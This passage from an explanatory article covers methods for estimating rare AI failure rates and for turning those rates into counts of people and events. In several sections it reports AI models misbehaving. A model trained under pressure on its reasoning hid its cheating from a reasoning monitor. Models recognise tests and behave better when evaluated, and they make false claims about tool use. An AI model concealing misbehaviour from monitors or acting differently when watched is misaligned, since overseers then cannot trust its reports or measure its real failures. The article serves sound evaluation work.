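The false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that the grader flags, and the detection rate is the share of failures that it flags. In the example, (1.0098% − 1%) ÷ (99% − 1%) = 0.01%, which is the true failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

The operator has to measure the grader's two rates on outputs that people have already checked, and those measurements are uncertain too. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in their confidence interval. When failures are common, the operator needs relatively few checked answers. For one mediocre grader they consider, about 200 narrow the interval to 10 percentage points. When failures are rare, small errors in the measured rates make the correction useless. If the false alarm rate in the example were 1.05 percent and the operator assumed 1 percent, the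 corrected failure rate would be about six times too high. If it were 0.95 percent, the corrected rate would be negative. Checking 10,000 good answers by hand would measure the false alarm rate only to within 0.2 percentage points, which is twenty times the failure rate the operator wants to measure. Reducing that margin to the size of the failure rate would take about 3.8 million good answers.

Weak graders make the corrected rate less reliable, because the correction divides by the difference between the detection and false alarm rates, and a small difference magnifies every error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that one AI grader, which would score 1 if it were perfect, had a difference of 0.38 on one model's answers to biology questions and only 0.09 on another's. Reusing one model's correction for both can save a lot of checking, but in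 the biology test it produced a confident finding that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends measuring and reporting the difference for each model separately. Even a large difference, such as the 0.98 in the medicine example, is not enough when failures are rare.

It is usually better to have people review every flag. Reviewing 10,098 flagged answers is a lot of work, but much less than reviewing a million, and reviewers who made no mistakes would find the 99 real failures among them. For some kinds of failure, even experts disagree about what counts as one. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers in mental health conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so a grader's "99 percent accuracy" on such answers would mean little.

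### When the grader misses failures

Reviewing flagged answers can't find failures that the grader didn't flag. The operator can look for these in a random sample of unflagged answers, but the rule of three applies again. If 3,000 unflagged answers contain no wrong doses, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000, or about 990 missed failures among the 989,902 unflagged answers. The operator can't tell from this sample whether there are 990 missed failures or only one, which is the actual number in the example.

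The detection rate can also change while a developer is using it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent, while terms related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning. A developer who counted only those terms would have concluded that cheating was declining. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

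The 36.4 percent is a share of the shortcuts, not of all the model's outputs. Suppose there were 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and their number rose by 26 percent, as the signs of cheating did. At the start, the model's reasoning would have openly discussed 888 shortcuts and omitted 112. At the end, it would have discussed 801 of 1,260 and omitted 459. A grader that reads only the reasoning, and catches every shortcut discussed there, would report a 10 percent fall. Correcting for the 88.8 percent detection rate measured at the start would still show a 10 percent fall, because the detection rate had dropped to 63.6 percent.

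Google avoids training its models directly against its monitors so that the models' reasoning stays useful for detecting misbehavior, according to another passage from the report, which thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Developers who rely on such a grader also need to remeasure its detection rate whenever the model changes. They need to find the failures for this test another way, such as by inspecting the finished solutions, because the grader's detection rate would look perfect on failures it had found itself.

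## Estimate failures too rare for ordinary tests

AI developers have some advantages over the aircraft engineers who can't test for one failure in a billion hours. They can ask a model the same question thousands of times, calculate how likely it was to give any particular answer, and save millions of real conversations to test the next model on. Researchers have used these advantages to estimate failure rates that an ordinary test would miss, but their estimates depend on additional assumptions.

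### Replay real conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes deployment simulation, a method OpenAI now uses before releasing a model to forecast how often it will fail. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next answer. An AI grader checks these answers for known kinds of failure, and the share that fail is the forecast. A separate automated audit looks for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the model's real answers to measure the forecast's error.

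The forecast avoids the bias of a challenge set because the conversations come from ordinary use. But Williams and colleagues left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

They tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with four models of the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of failure. For GPT-5.4, they registered their forecasts before looking at the results so that they could not adjust the forecasts to fit. They filed the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, but replaced them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. By then people had been using the model for weeks, but nobody on the team had looked at the failure rates that would test the forecasts.

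The median error across all the models was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. OpenAI describes the largest errors as roughly tenfold, but one forecast for GPT-5.4 was worse than that. Some of the forecasts, per 100,000 answers, were:

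| Kind of failure | Rate for the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tool use | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tool use would triple, which nobody could have worked out from the previous model's rate. But it also predicted that calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, would nearly disappear. The rate of calculator hacking instead tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

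To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Users' questions were the same in the simulation and in real use, so any large difference in failure rates had to come from the way the simulation ran the model. Such differences accounted for most of the largest errors, and without them the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was software that generated answers differently from the live service. They have since fixed it, so later forecasts may be better.

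A forecaster could skip the simulation and assume that the new model will fail as often as the last one. The simulation was closer than this simple guess for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was no better. Many rates hardly changed between the two models, and in those cases the old rate is hard to improve on. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer for eight. For changes of that size in prohibited content, across three model releases, it correctly predicted whether the rate would go up or down in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's challenge sets. So the simulation is most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, but developers can't know in advance whether it will.

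OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues had roughly 200,000 conversations from each of the older models, so a behavior at that rate would appear about once per sample. A sample of that size with no failures would still leave an upper limit of 1 in 67,000 on the failure rate. Even the forecast for extremist content, at 1.3 per 100,000, is probably based on two or three flagged answers. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of a million.

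Williams and colleagues suggest, as a next step, that developers could estimate lower failure rates by replaying more of the dangerous conversations and correcting for the oversampling. Suppose that one in 1,000 questions to the medicine service comes from someone who may have taken an overdose. The operator collects 20,000 such questions over 20 days, replays them all, and finds four answers that could be fatal. That is 0.02 percent of overdose questions, or 1 in 5 million of all questions. A random sample of 20,000 questions would have included only about 20 overdose questions and almost certainly none of the fatal answers. The estimate omits fatal answers to other questions, so the operator has to know which kinds of questions are dangerous.

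Replaying is harder when a model works as an agent, because its next step depends on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that developers want to forecast. For 120,000 coding tasks from its own staff, OpenAI had a second model imitate the tools' responses. A third model then compared real and simulated runs. When the second model had little information, the third mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. After OpenAI supplied the original code and records of earlier tool responses, among other things, this rose to 49.5 percent, about the rate expected from guessing.

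OpenAI has since used the approach on a newer model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's overview doesn't give the number of flags for either model.

### When the model recognizes the test

If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, its measured failure rate will be too low. Suppose a model fails on 1 percent of ordinary questions but only 0.1 percent of questions it believes are part of a test. If it recognizes 99 percent of the test questions, the measured failure rate will be 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 1%, or about 0.11 percent. That is roughly a ninth of the true rate, and adding more questions of the same kind would not correct the error.

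Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each transcript of its own work came from real use or from a test. It labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones. The mislabeled real conversations seem to have come largely from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

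A model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise think about whether it is being tested. In 27 percent of tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend), GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. It did so in 1.2 percent of tests for cheating, 0.018 percent of real conversations and 0.007 percent of replayed ones. An AI monitor judged that these thoughts influenced the model's decisions more often in the scheming and cheating tests than in the replays. None of these figures measures how much the failure rate itself changed, which would require putting the model in the same situations with and without the signs of a test.

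Replaying real conversations removes most of those signs, which is a good reason to trust the resulting rates more than those from artificial tests. But developers may not be able to keep checking whether a model recognizes tests by reading its reasoning. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Explicit mentions of being tested could become rarer even if the model recognizes just as many tests, as with cheating in Google's training run.

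### Replays by outsiders

Independent researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues report that replaying 100,000 of these conversations produced forecasts that were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

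That is surprisingly good for such old data, but some errors were much larger than average. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, which included more models, 95 percent of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agents, such as false claims about tools, errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3 percent were only a greeting, so they include little of the long, tool-heavy work in which such failures occur.

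An outsider can use WildChat to tell a failure that happens in one answer in 100 from one that happens in one in 10,000. WildChat is much less useful for deciding which of two similar models is safer. The WildChat forecasts were right 64 percent of the time about which of two GPT-5 models would do better on a given kind of failure, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### Extrapolate from the worst test questions

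Questions differ in how likely they are to produce a failure. Jones and colleagues use "elicitation probability" to mean the chance that a model's answer to a particular question shows the unwanted behavior. If a developer asks one question 1,000 times and three answers are harmful, the question's estimated elicitation probability is 0.3 percent.

The more questions people ask, the more dangerous the worst of them is likely to be, because there are more chances for an unusual one to come up. Jones and colleagues found that this increase is often regular enough to extrapolate. Let p be the elicitation probability that only one question in n exceeds. Then, for large n,

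−ln(p) = C × n^(−d)

where C and d are constants that the developer estimates from the test. In practice, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability into a score, −ln(−ln(p)), which turns the relationship into a straight line when plotted against ln(n). They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of questions expected after release.

Suppose that in a test of the medicine service, one question in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, or 10^(−6), and one question in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above one in 10,000, or 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the formula, it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase in the number of questions:

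| One question in | Has an elicitation probability above | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

None of the questions in this test would have looked dangerous. Yet the operator should expect about one in every 100,000 user questions to produce a wrong dose in at least 1 of every 60 answers to it.

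The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The theory gives reasons to expect this pattern in a large enough test, but 1,000 questions may not be enough. Because the line is based on only ten questions, a few unusual ones can change the forecast greatly.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude models from 2024, using questions that sought dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72 percent were, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the 28 percent that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by more than three orders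 of magnitude on average. Because most of the probabilities were tiny, the errors still averaged less than two percentage points.

The direction of a forecast's error also matters, because an estimate that is too low can hide a real danger, while one that is too high leads to false alarms and wasted work. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way of scoring estimates of rare failures that accounts for both problems. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the worst question were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that assumed the scores follow a bell curve.

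Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. The same dangerous information can appear in many other wordings, so this probability is lower than the chance of a harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled real answers and counted those that contained a key term. Three times out of four, the method correctly predicted whether the worst question would have more than a 50 percent chance of eliciting such an answer.

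Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, because checking a longer forecast would have taken millions of questions. A developer who tests 1,000 questions and expects a billion would be extrapolating by six. The test questions also came from the same source as the questions the forecasts covered. After release, people who want dangerous information can learn which questions work and ask more of them, and Jones and colleagues did not study how accurate their forecasts would be in that case.

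### Sample from an altered copy of the model

Asking every test question thousands of times is expensive. Angell and colleagues cut the cost with importance sampling, an established statistical technique in which researchers make a rare event more common and then correct for it. They make a copy of the model, alter it so that it gives harmful answers more often, and collect answers from the copy. Each answer gets a weight:

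weight = probability of the answer from the original model ÷ probability of the answer from the altered copy

The estimated failure rate of the original model is then

estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of the failed answers ÷ number of answers sampled

Suppose the medicine service gives a certain wrong dose in one of every 10,000 answers to a question, and an altered copy gives it in 20 percent of answers. The operator samples 500 answers from the copy and finds 100 with the wrong dose. Each of these 100 answers has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0005. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct rate. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have had only a 5 percent chance of including the wrong dose.

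The method works badly if the copy doesn't fail in the same ways as the original. Suppose the original model gives a second wrong dose in one of every 20,000 answers, but the altered copy gives it in only one of every 100,000. A sample of 500 answers from the copy will almost certainly not include it, and the estimate will be a third too low with no sign that anything is missing. In the rare sample that does include it, that one answer has a weight of 5 and adds a percentage point to the estimate, which is then about 70 times too high. The estimates are correct on average over many samples, but an operator usually has only one. For this reason, Angell and colleagues look for a copy that fails often while staying close to the original.

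Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on the same harmful requests used for repeated sampling. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of these requests when sampled once, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent when sampled 10,000 times per request. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, also started at 1.6 percent but reached only 63.9 percent, so a test with one answer per request would have made the two models look equally safe. Importance sampling gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and Angell and colleagues report that 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

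This check is weak for much rarer failures. At a rate of one in 10,000, the 10,000 ordinary answers used for comparison contain only one failure on average. Some published estimates are below one in a billion, and sampling on this scale could not have confirmed them.

Rewording the requests changed the estimates much more than the choice of sampling method did. Angell and colleagues had another AI model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around safeguards. For one request, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst rewording. The worst wording is not typical, but with enough users somebody will probably use it. A low failure rate for one version of a question is therefore poor evidence that a model handles the topic safely.

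Developers can estimate failures too rare for ordinary tests by estimating how likely each of many wordings is to elicit the failure and then extrapolating, as Jones and colleagues do. Angell and colleagues used 30 percent of their reworded requests to forecast the worst of the other 70 percent, with good results. That is much easier than forecasting a real deployment, because the set they forecast was only a little over twice the size of the set they learned from.

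Work from late 2026 has extended importance sampling to much rarer events, though so far in small models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to build the altered copy without examples of the failure, which earlier methods need and which are hard to get when the failure is rare. The researchers tested it on more than 300 events as rare as one in a billion, all with probabilities that they could estimate independently. For one group of events, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after counting the computation needed to make the copy. With 128 answers per estimate, 95 percent of the estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 16. The tests checked whether certain pieces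 of text appeared in an answer, which is much easier than checking whether the answer is harmful.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an altered copy of the model. The original model writes many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals. At each pause, the researchers copy the partial answers that look most likely to end in a failure, drop some of the rest, and adjust each answer's weight in the estimate to compensate. Suppose there are 100 partial answers with a weight of 0.01 each, and two look likely to fail. The researchers replace those two with 50 copies that share their combined weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each. If five of the copies end in a failure and no other answer does, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2 percent.

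If the researchers are bad at picking out dangerous partial answers, the estimate is less precise but still correct on average. They can also apply a new definition of failure to the answers they already have, whereas an altered copy built around the old definition may rarely produce the new kind of failure.

### What the methods need and what they cannot supply

The methods measure different things, so their results aren't directly comparable. A replay gives a failure rate over all answers in the sampled traffic, while importance sampling gives the failure rate for one question. To get an overall rate from importance sampling, a developer would have to estimate the rate for each question in a representative set and average the results.

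| Method | What it needs | How far researchers have checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying conversations | Recent traffic, the new model and a grader | Rates down to about 1 in 200,000 answers |
| Extrapolating from the worst questions | Questions like those users will ask, and an elicitation probability for each | Up to 1,000 times as many questions as in the test |
| Importance sampling | The model's weights (its internal numerical settings) and a grader | About 1 in 10,000 for harmful answers, and 1 in a billion for simple events in small models |

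Companies that keep their models and conversations private can use all of these methods, but outsiders are mostly limited to public conversations and openly available models. The grader's mistakes affect the estimates from every method, and altering a model to produce more failures does not help a grader recognize them.

None of the methods can predict the future mix of users. A new feature or a news event can bring in people who ask questions that were rare in last month's traffic, and a more capable model may attract uses that nobody tried with the old one. Developers can reduce the problem by using the most recent conversations and repeating the estimate after release, but by then users will already have encountered the failures.

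Failures that nobody has defined are even harder to estimate. Extrapolation and importance sampling both start from a definition of the failure, so they can't find new kinds. The audit in OpenAI's simulations can find them, at least in principle. Williams and colleagues found that it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. But this is only one success, found in retrospect, and the failure was fairly common.

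One estimate of what an audit could miss assumes that it would detect any new kind of failure that appeared at least ten times in a sample. Under that assumption, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations could rule out new kinds of failure more common than about 1 in 35,000 answers. For a replay of 200,000 answers, the limit is about 1 in 10,000. In a service that gives a million answers a day, a new kind of failure just below that limit would happen almost 100 times a day, and the audit before release could have missed it.

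## Convert the rate into numbers of people and events

To turn a published failure rate into an expected count, readers need the exposure for the same system, in the same unit. They can usually find the rate in a report but often have to piece together the exposure from other sources.

### Disallowed answers from GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts how often Sol, one of three GPT-5.6 models released in July 2026, will give disallowed answers. OpenAI made the forecasts by replaying past conversations. It estimates that 8.6 of every 100,000 answers will break its harassment policy. Compared with the previous model, GPT-5.5, it expects disallowed sexual content to rise from 50 to 70 answers per 100,000, and disallowed answers about mental health to fall from 30 to 20 per 100,000. OpenAI calls the 40 percent relative increase in sexual content notable but the absolute rate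 low, and concludes that Sol meets its safety bar in this area.

Each message to ChatGPT normally gets one answer, so the number of messages can serve as the exposure. In July 2025, 700 million weekly users sent about 18 billion messages a week. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI* gives a slightly later figure of more than 3 billion a day, or 21 billion a week. There seems to be no newer total. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a page of usage statistics updated in October, breaks messages down by topic and ranks countries by messages per person, but doesn't give the total.

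The user count is more recent, at 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users by late September 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. If each user still sends about 26 messages a week, as in July 2025, they now send 31 billion a week in total. At 30 messages per user, the rate implied by the higher figure from August 2025, the total would be 36 billion. Usage per person may have changed since then. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up, but the many recent users would pull the average down.

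If Sol answered every message, the expected counts per week would be:

| Disallowed content | Forecast rate | At 18 billion messages | At 31 billion messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, Sol | 0.0086% | 1.5 million | 2.7 million |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.5 | 0.05% | 9 million | 15.5 million |
| Sexual content, Sol | 0.07% | 12.6 million | 21.7 million |
| Mental health, GPT-5.5 | 0.03% | 5.4 million | 9.3 million |
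| Mental health, Sol | 0.02% | 3.6 million | 6.2 million |

Seven answers in 10,000 is a low rate, but at the higher traffic figure, the increase in sexual content alone comes to about 6 million answers a week.

These counts are sensitive to rounding. A fall from 0.03 to 0.02 percent is a fall of a third, but OpenAI puts the reduction in bad mental health answers at roughly 40 percent, so the unrounded rates must be a little different. Depending on those rates, 31 billion messages a week would include between 3.1 and 4.3 million fewer bad mental health answers. The increase in sexual content could also be partly chance. OpenAI tested each category for changes at a significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for the number of categories, so about one in ten categories with no real change might still appear to have changed.

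### Carry the uncertainty through

Sol answers only some messages. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reported in August that users on the free and cheap Go plans would get Luna by default, while Plus and Pro subscribers get Sol. OpenAI's forecasts don't cover Luna. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI has just over 100 million paying customers, including businesses. That is about 8 percent of weekly users. If all of them use Sol and send as many messages as everyone else, Sol answers 8 percent of messages. If they each send three times as many, it answers 21 percent.

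The simplest way to carry such uncertainty into a count is to multiply all the low values together, and then all the high ones. For the harassment rate, OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT-5.5 with what GPT-5.5 had really done, and the median error was a factor of 1.2. Applying that factor in both directions gives:

| Quantity | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassing answers per 100,000 | 7.2 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
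| ChatGPT messages a week | 31 billion | 36 billion | 1.2 |
| Share answered by Sol | 8% | 21% | 2.6 |
| Harassing answers from Sol a week | 190,000 | 800,000 | 4.3 |

This makes the range somewhat too wide if the errors are unrelated, because all three are unlikely to be at the same extreme. The range may also be too narrow, because about half the categories had errors larger than the median of 1.2, and OpenAI found the largest errors among the rarer kinds of failure. Most of the uncertainty comes from Sol's share of the traffic. OpenAI could remove that part by publishing how many answers the model gives, which would help readers more than a better simulation would.

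The range does not account for other problems. OpenAI's replay again left out some kinds of conversation, and the company warns that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviors. The forecasts also describe what the model produces before other safeguards act, so 8.6 per 100,000 is not strictly a residual failure rate. OpenAI scans some conversations and blocks unsafe answers as the model writes them, so the number of harassing answers that reach users each week might be lower than 190,000.

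Nor is the count a number of people, because a small group who ask for such material may get most of these answers.

When a count is this large, chance variation around the expected number is negligible, but it matters when the expected count is small. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per use is expected once in a million uses, yet it happens three or more times in 8 percent of runs of that length. An operator who plans only for the expected count may be unprepared for the additional failures.

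### Errors in Google's AI Overviews

The New York Times made the same kind of conversion in April 2026 for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. It had asked Oumi, an AI startup, to check their accuracy. Oumi ran 4,326 searches and found that 85 percent of the answers were accurate in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model. In its article, republished as The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), the newspaper combined these results with Google's 5 trillion searches a year to estimate tens of millions of wrong answers an hour.

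Other outlets started from the same test and published different counts. TechSpot gave more than 57 million an hour, which is 10 percent of all searches. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, gave about 225 billion a year, or 26 million an hour. Nine percent of 5 trillion searches is 450 billion, so Chandler's figure would follow if only half of all searches produced an Overview. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) rightly cautions that such counts are hard to determine.

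The error rate is doubtful too. Oumi used SimpleQA, a challenge set from OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, it consists of factual questions that at least one AI model had failed. Google objected that the questions don't resemble real searches and that some of the reference answers are wrong. Oumi also used an AI model to grade the answers. With 4,326 searches, the statistical margin on the 9 percent is less than one percentage point either way, which makes the estimate look far more certain than it is.

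Even if only half of searches showed an Overview and the real error rate were a tenth of Oumi's, there would be about 2.6 million wrong answers an hour. "Millions an hour" is therefore a reasonable claim, but "57 million" is much too precise.

The count also depends on whether poorly sourced answers are treated as failures. Among the accurate answers, the share whose linked pages did not fully support them rose from 37 to 56 percent between the two tests. The failure rate fell from 15 to 9 percent if only wrong answers are counted, but rose from 46 to 60 percent if poorly supported answers are included.

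### Failures add up over days and steps

One person's chance of experiencing a failure also grows with repeated use. If a system fails 0.1 percent of the time and somebody uses it once a day, the chance of at least one failure is 31 percent over a year (1 − 0.999^365) and 97 percent over ten years.

The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a long task, which matters for AI agents that work through many actions without a person checking each one. If every step has a 99 percent chance of going right, the chance of finishing without an error is 0.99 multiplied by itself once per step:

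| Steps | Chance of finishing without an error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

To complete 100 steps without an error 99 percent of the time, the agent can make only one error in 10,000 steps. This calculation treats every error as final. If an agent makes an error on 1 percent of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, its effective error rate is 0.1 percent per step, and it completes 100 steps with no unrepaired errors 90 percent of the time. For long tasks, the ability to recover from errors can therefore matter as much as the error rate itself. Some errors can't be repaired, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

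Both calculations assume that failures are independent. If a million people each use the system daily and it fails 0.1 percent of the time on average, the expected count is 365,000 failures a year. If everyone runs the same risk each day, those failures fall on about 306,000 people. But if the system fails 10 percent of the time for one user in 100, perhaps because of an unusual accent, and never for anybody else, the average rate and expected count stay the same, while only 10,000 people experience any failures, averaging more than 36 each. A randomly chosen user then has a 1 percent chance of at least one failure in a year, rather than a 31 percent chance.

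Errors across the steps of a task can be related in the same way. Suppose an agent misunderstands its instructions in 1 percent of tasks and gets every step of those tasks wrong, but makes no errors in the rest. Its error rate per step is 1 percent, and 99 percent of its tasks succeed. Multiplying the success rates of the steps as if they were independent would greatly underestimate how many tasks succeed. Developers should therefore measure the success rate of whole tasks wherever they can.

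### Failures that arrive together

Copies of one AI model have the same flaws, so they tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a copy to rank emergency patients by urgency, and each copy gives unsafe rankings on 1 percent of days. On an average day, ten hospitals get unsafe rankings. If the failures are independent, the number will nearly always be between 3 and 20, and staff can send patients to a neighboring hospital. If the copies all fail on the same days, the average is still ten, but on one day in 100 all 1,000 hospitals get unsafe rankings and the neighboring ones can't help.

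Most real cases lie in between. If every pair of copies has the same correlation, written ρ, the standard deviation of the daily count (a measure of how far it typically strays from its average) is

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

where n is the number of copies and p the failure rate. With 1,000 copies and a failure rate of 1 percent, the standard deviation is 3 when the copies are independent (ρ = 0) and about 100 when they always fail together (ρ = 1). A correlation of only 0.05 already raises it to 22. Since the count can't go below zero, this means many quiet days and a few very bad ones. Two copies with a correlation of 0.05 would look almost unrelated, so an operator who compared a few hospitals could easily miss it.

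Failures can also cluster because of what people ask. If every copy of a model gives the wrong dose for one drug, and people mostly ask about that drug in the week after a news report, most of the year's wrong doses will be given in that week. But a single correction can remove a shared flaw from every copy.

Planners need both the expected number of failures and the number that could plausibly occur at once. An insurer or an emergency service may care more about the second number.

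### A university that did the multiplication

Turnitin, a company whose software checks student papers for plagiarism, added a detector for AI-written text in April 2023 and claimed a false positive rate of 1 percent. Vanderbilt University switched the detector off. Its *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) multiplied that rate by the 75,000 papers the university had submitted in 2022 and found that the detector could wrongly label about 750 papers a year as partly AI-written.

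The 75,000 papers were a good base for the estimate. Only a paper written by a person can be a false positive, and nearly all of these were at risk because ChatGPT did not come out until the end of November 2022. The rate was less clear. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) explains that Turnitin's figure was "less than 1%" and applied to documents in which the detector found more than 20 percent AI writing. So 750 was closer to an upper limit on false positives above the 20 percent mark, and it left out any below it.

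Vanderbilt also gave other reasons for the decision. It objected that Turnitin had not explained how the detector worked, worried about student privacy with other companies' detectors, and cited evidence that AI detectors more often flag non-native English speakers. But "about 750 student papers" made the harm more concrete than "1 percent" did. The risk to each student also grows with each paper. Someone who writes ten papers a year for four years would have a 33 percent chance of at least one false flag, if the flags were independent. If the detector keeps flagging the same writing styles, fewer students would be affected, but some would face repeated accusations.

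Vanderbilt's calculation covers only the harm from using the detector. Without the detector, instructors have to judge for themselves, and they will sometimes accuse innocent students too. The university advised them to compare a suspicious paper with the student's earlier work and look for invented sources. If instructors wrongly suspected 0.2 percent of papers, that would be 150 a year, and the detector would have added about 600. If they wrongly suspected 2 percent, the detector might have reduced false accusations. Vanderbilt did not estimate this rate.

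### Do counts punish scale?

Any system that enough people use will produce a frightening count of errors. Google's count would be enormous even if its Overviews were more accurate than any other source, while a careless rival with a thousand users would make too few errors to reach the news. If 100 companies shared Google's searches equally and made errors at the same rate, each would have a hundredth of the count, but the public would receive as many wrong answers. Judging systems by their counts alone would therefore reward companies for being small, even if their systems were no safer.

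This is a good argument against using a count to compare two systems, but a weaker one against publishing the count, which shows how much a safety measure is worth. Suppose a filter costs 1 million euros a year and prevents one wrong dose in every million answers. For the medicine service, with a million answers a day, it prevents 365 wrong doses a year at about 2,700 euros each. For a rival with 10,000 answers a day, it prevents fewer than four, at about 274,000 euros each. We can reasonably expect the larger service to buy the filter even if both have the same failure rate. Scale can also be a danger in itself, since 100 separate search engines would probably not all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas a single large one could repeat it to all its users.

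A fair report gives the rate and the count together, along with the failures that would have happened otherwise. The difference is

additional failures = exposure × (failure rate − failure rate of the alternative)

The Decoder argues that AI Overviews should be judged by whether people end up with more correct information than they would without them, which Oumi's test did not measure. Suppose Overviews appeared on every search and were wrong 9 percent of the time. The headline count would be 51 million errors an hour, regardless of how often ordinary search results misled people. If people who read those results came away with a wrong answer 12 percent of the time, Overviews would prevent about 17 million errors an hour. If they did so 6 percent of the time, Overviews would add about 17 million.

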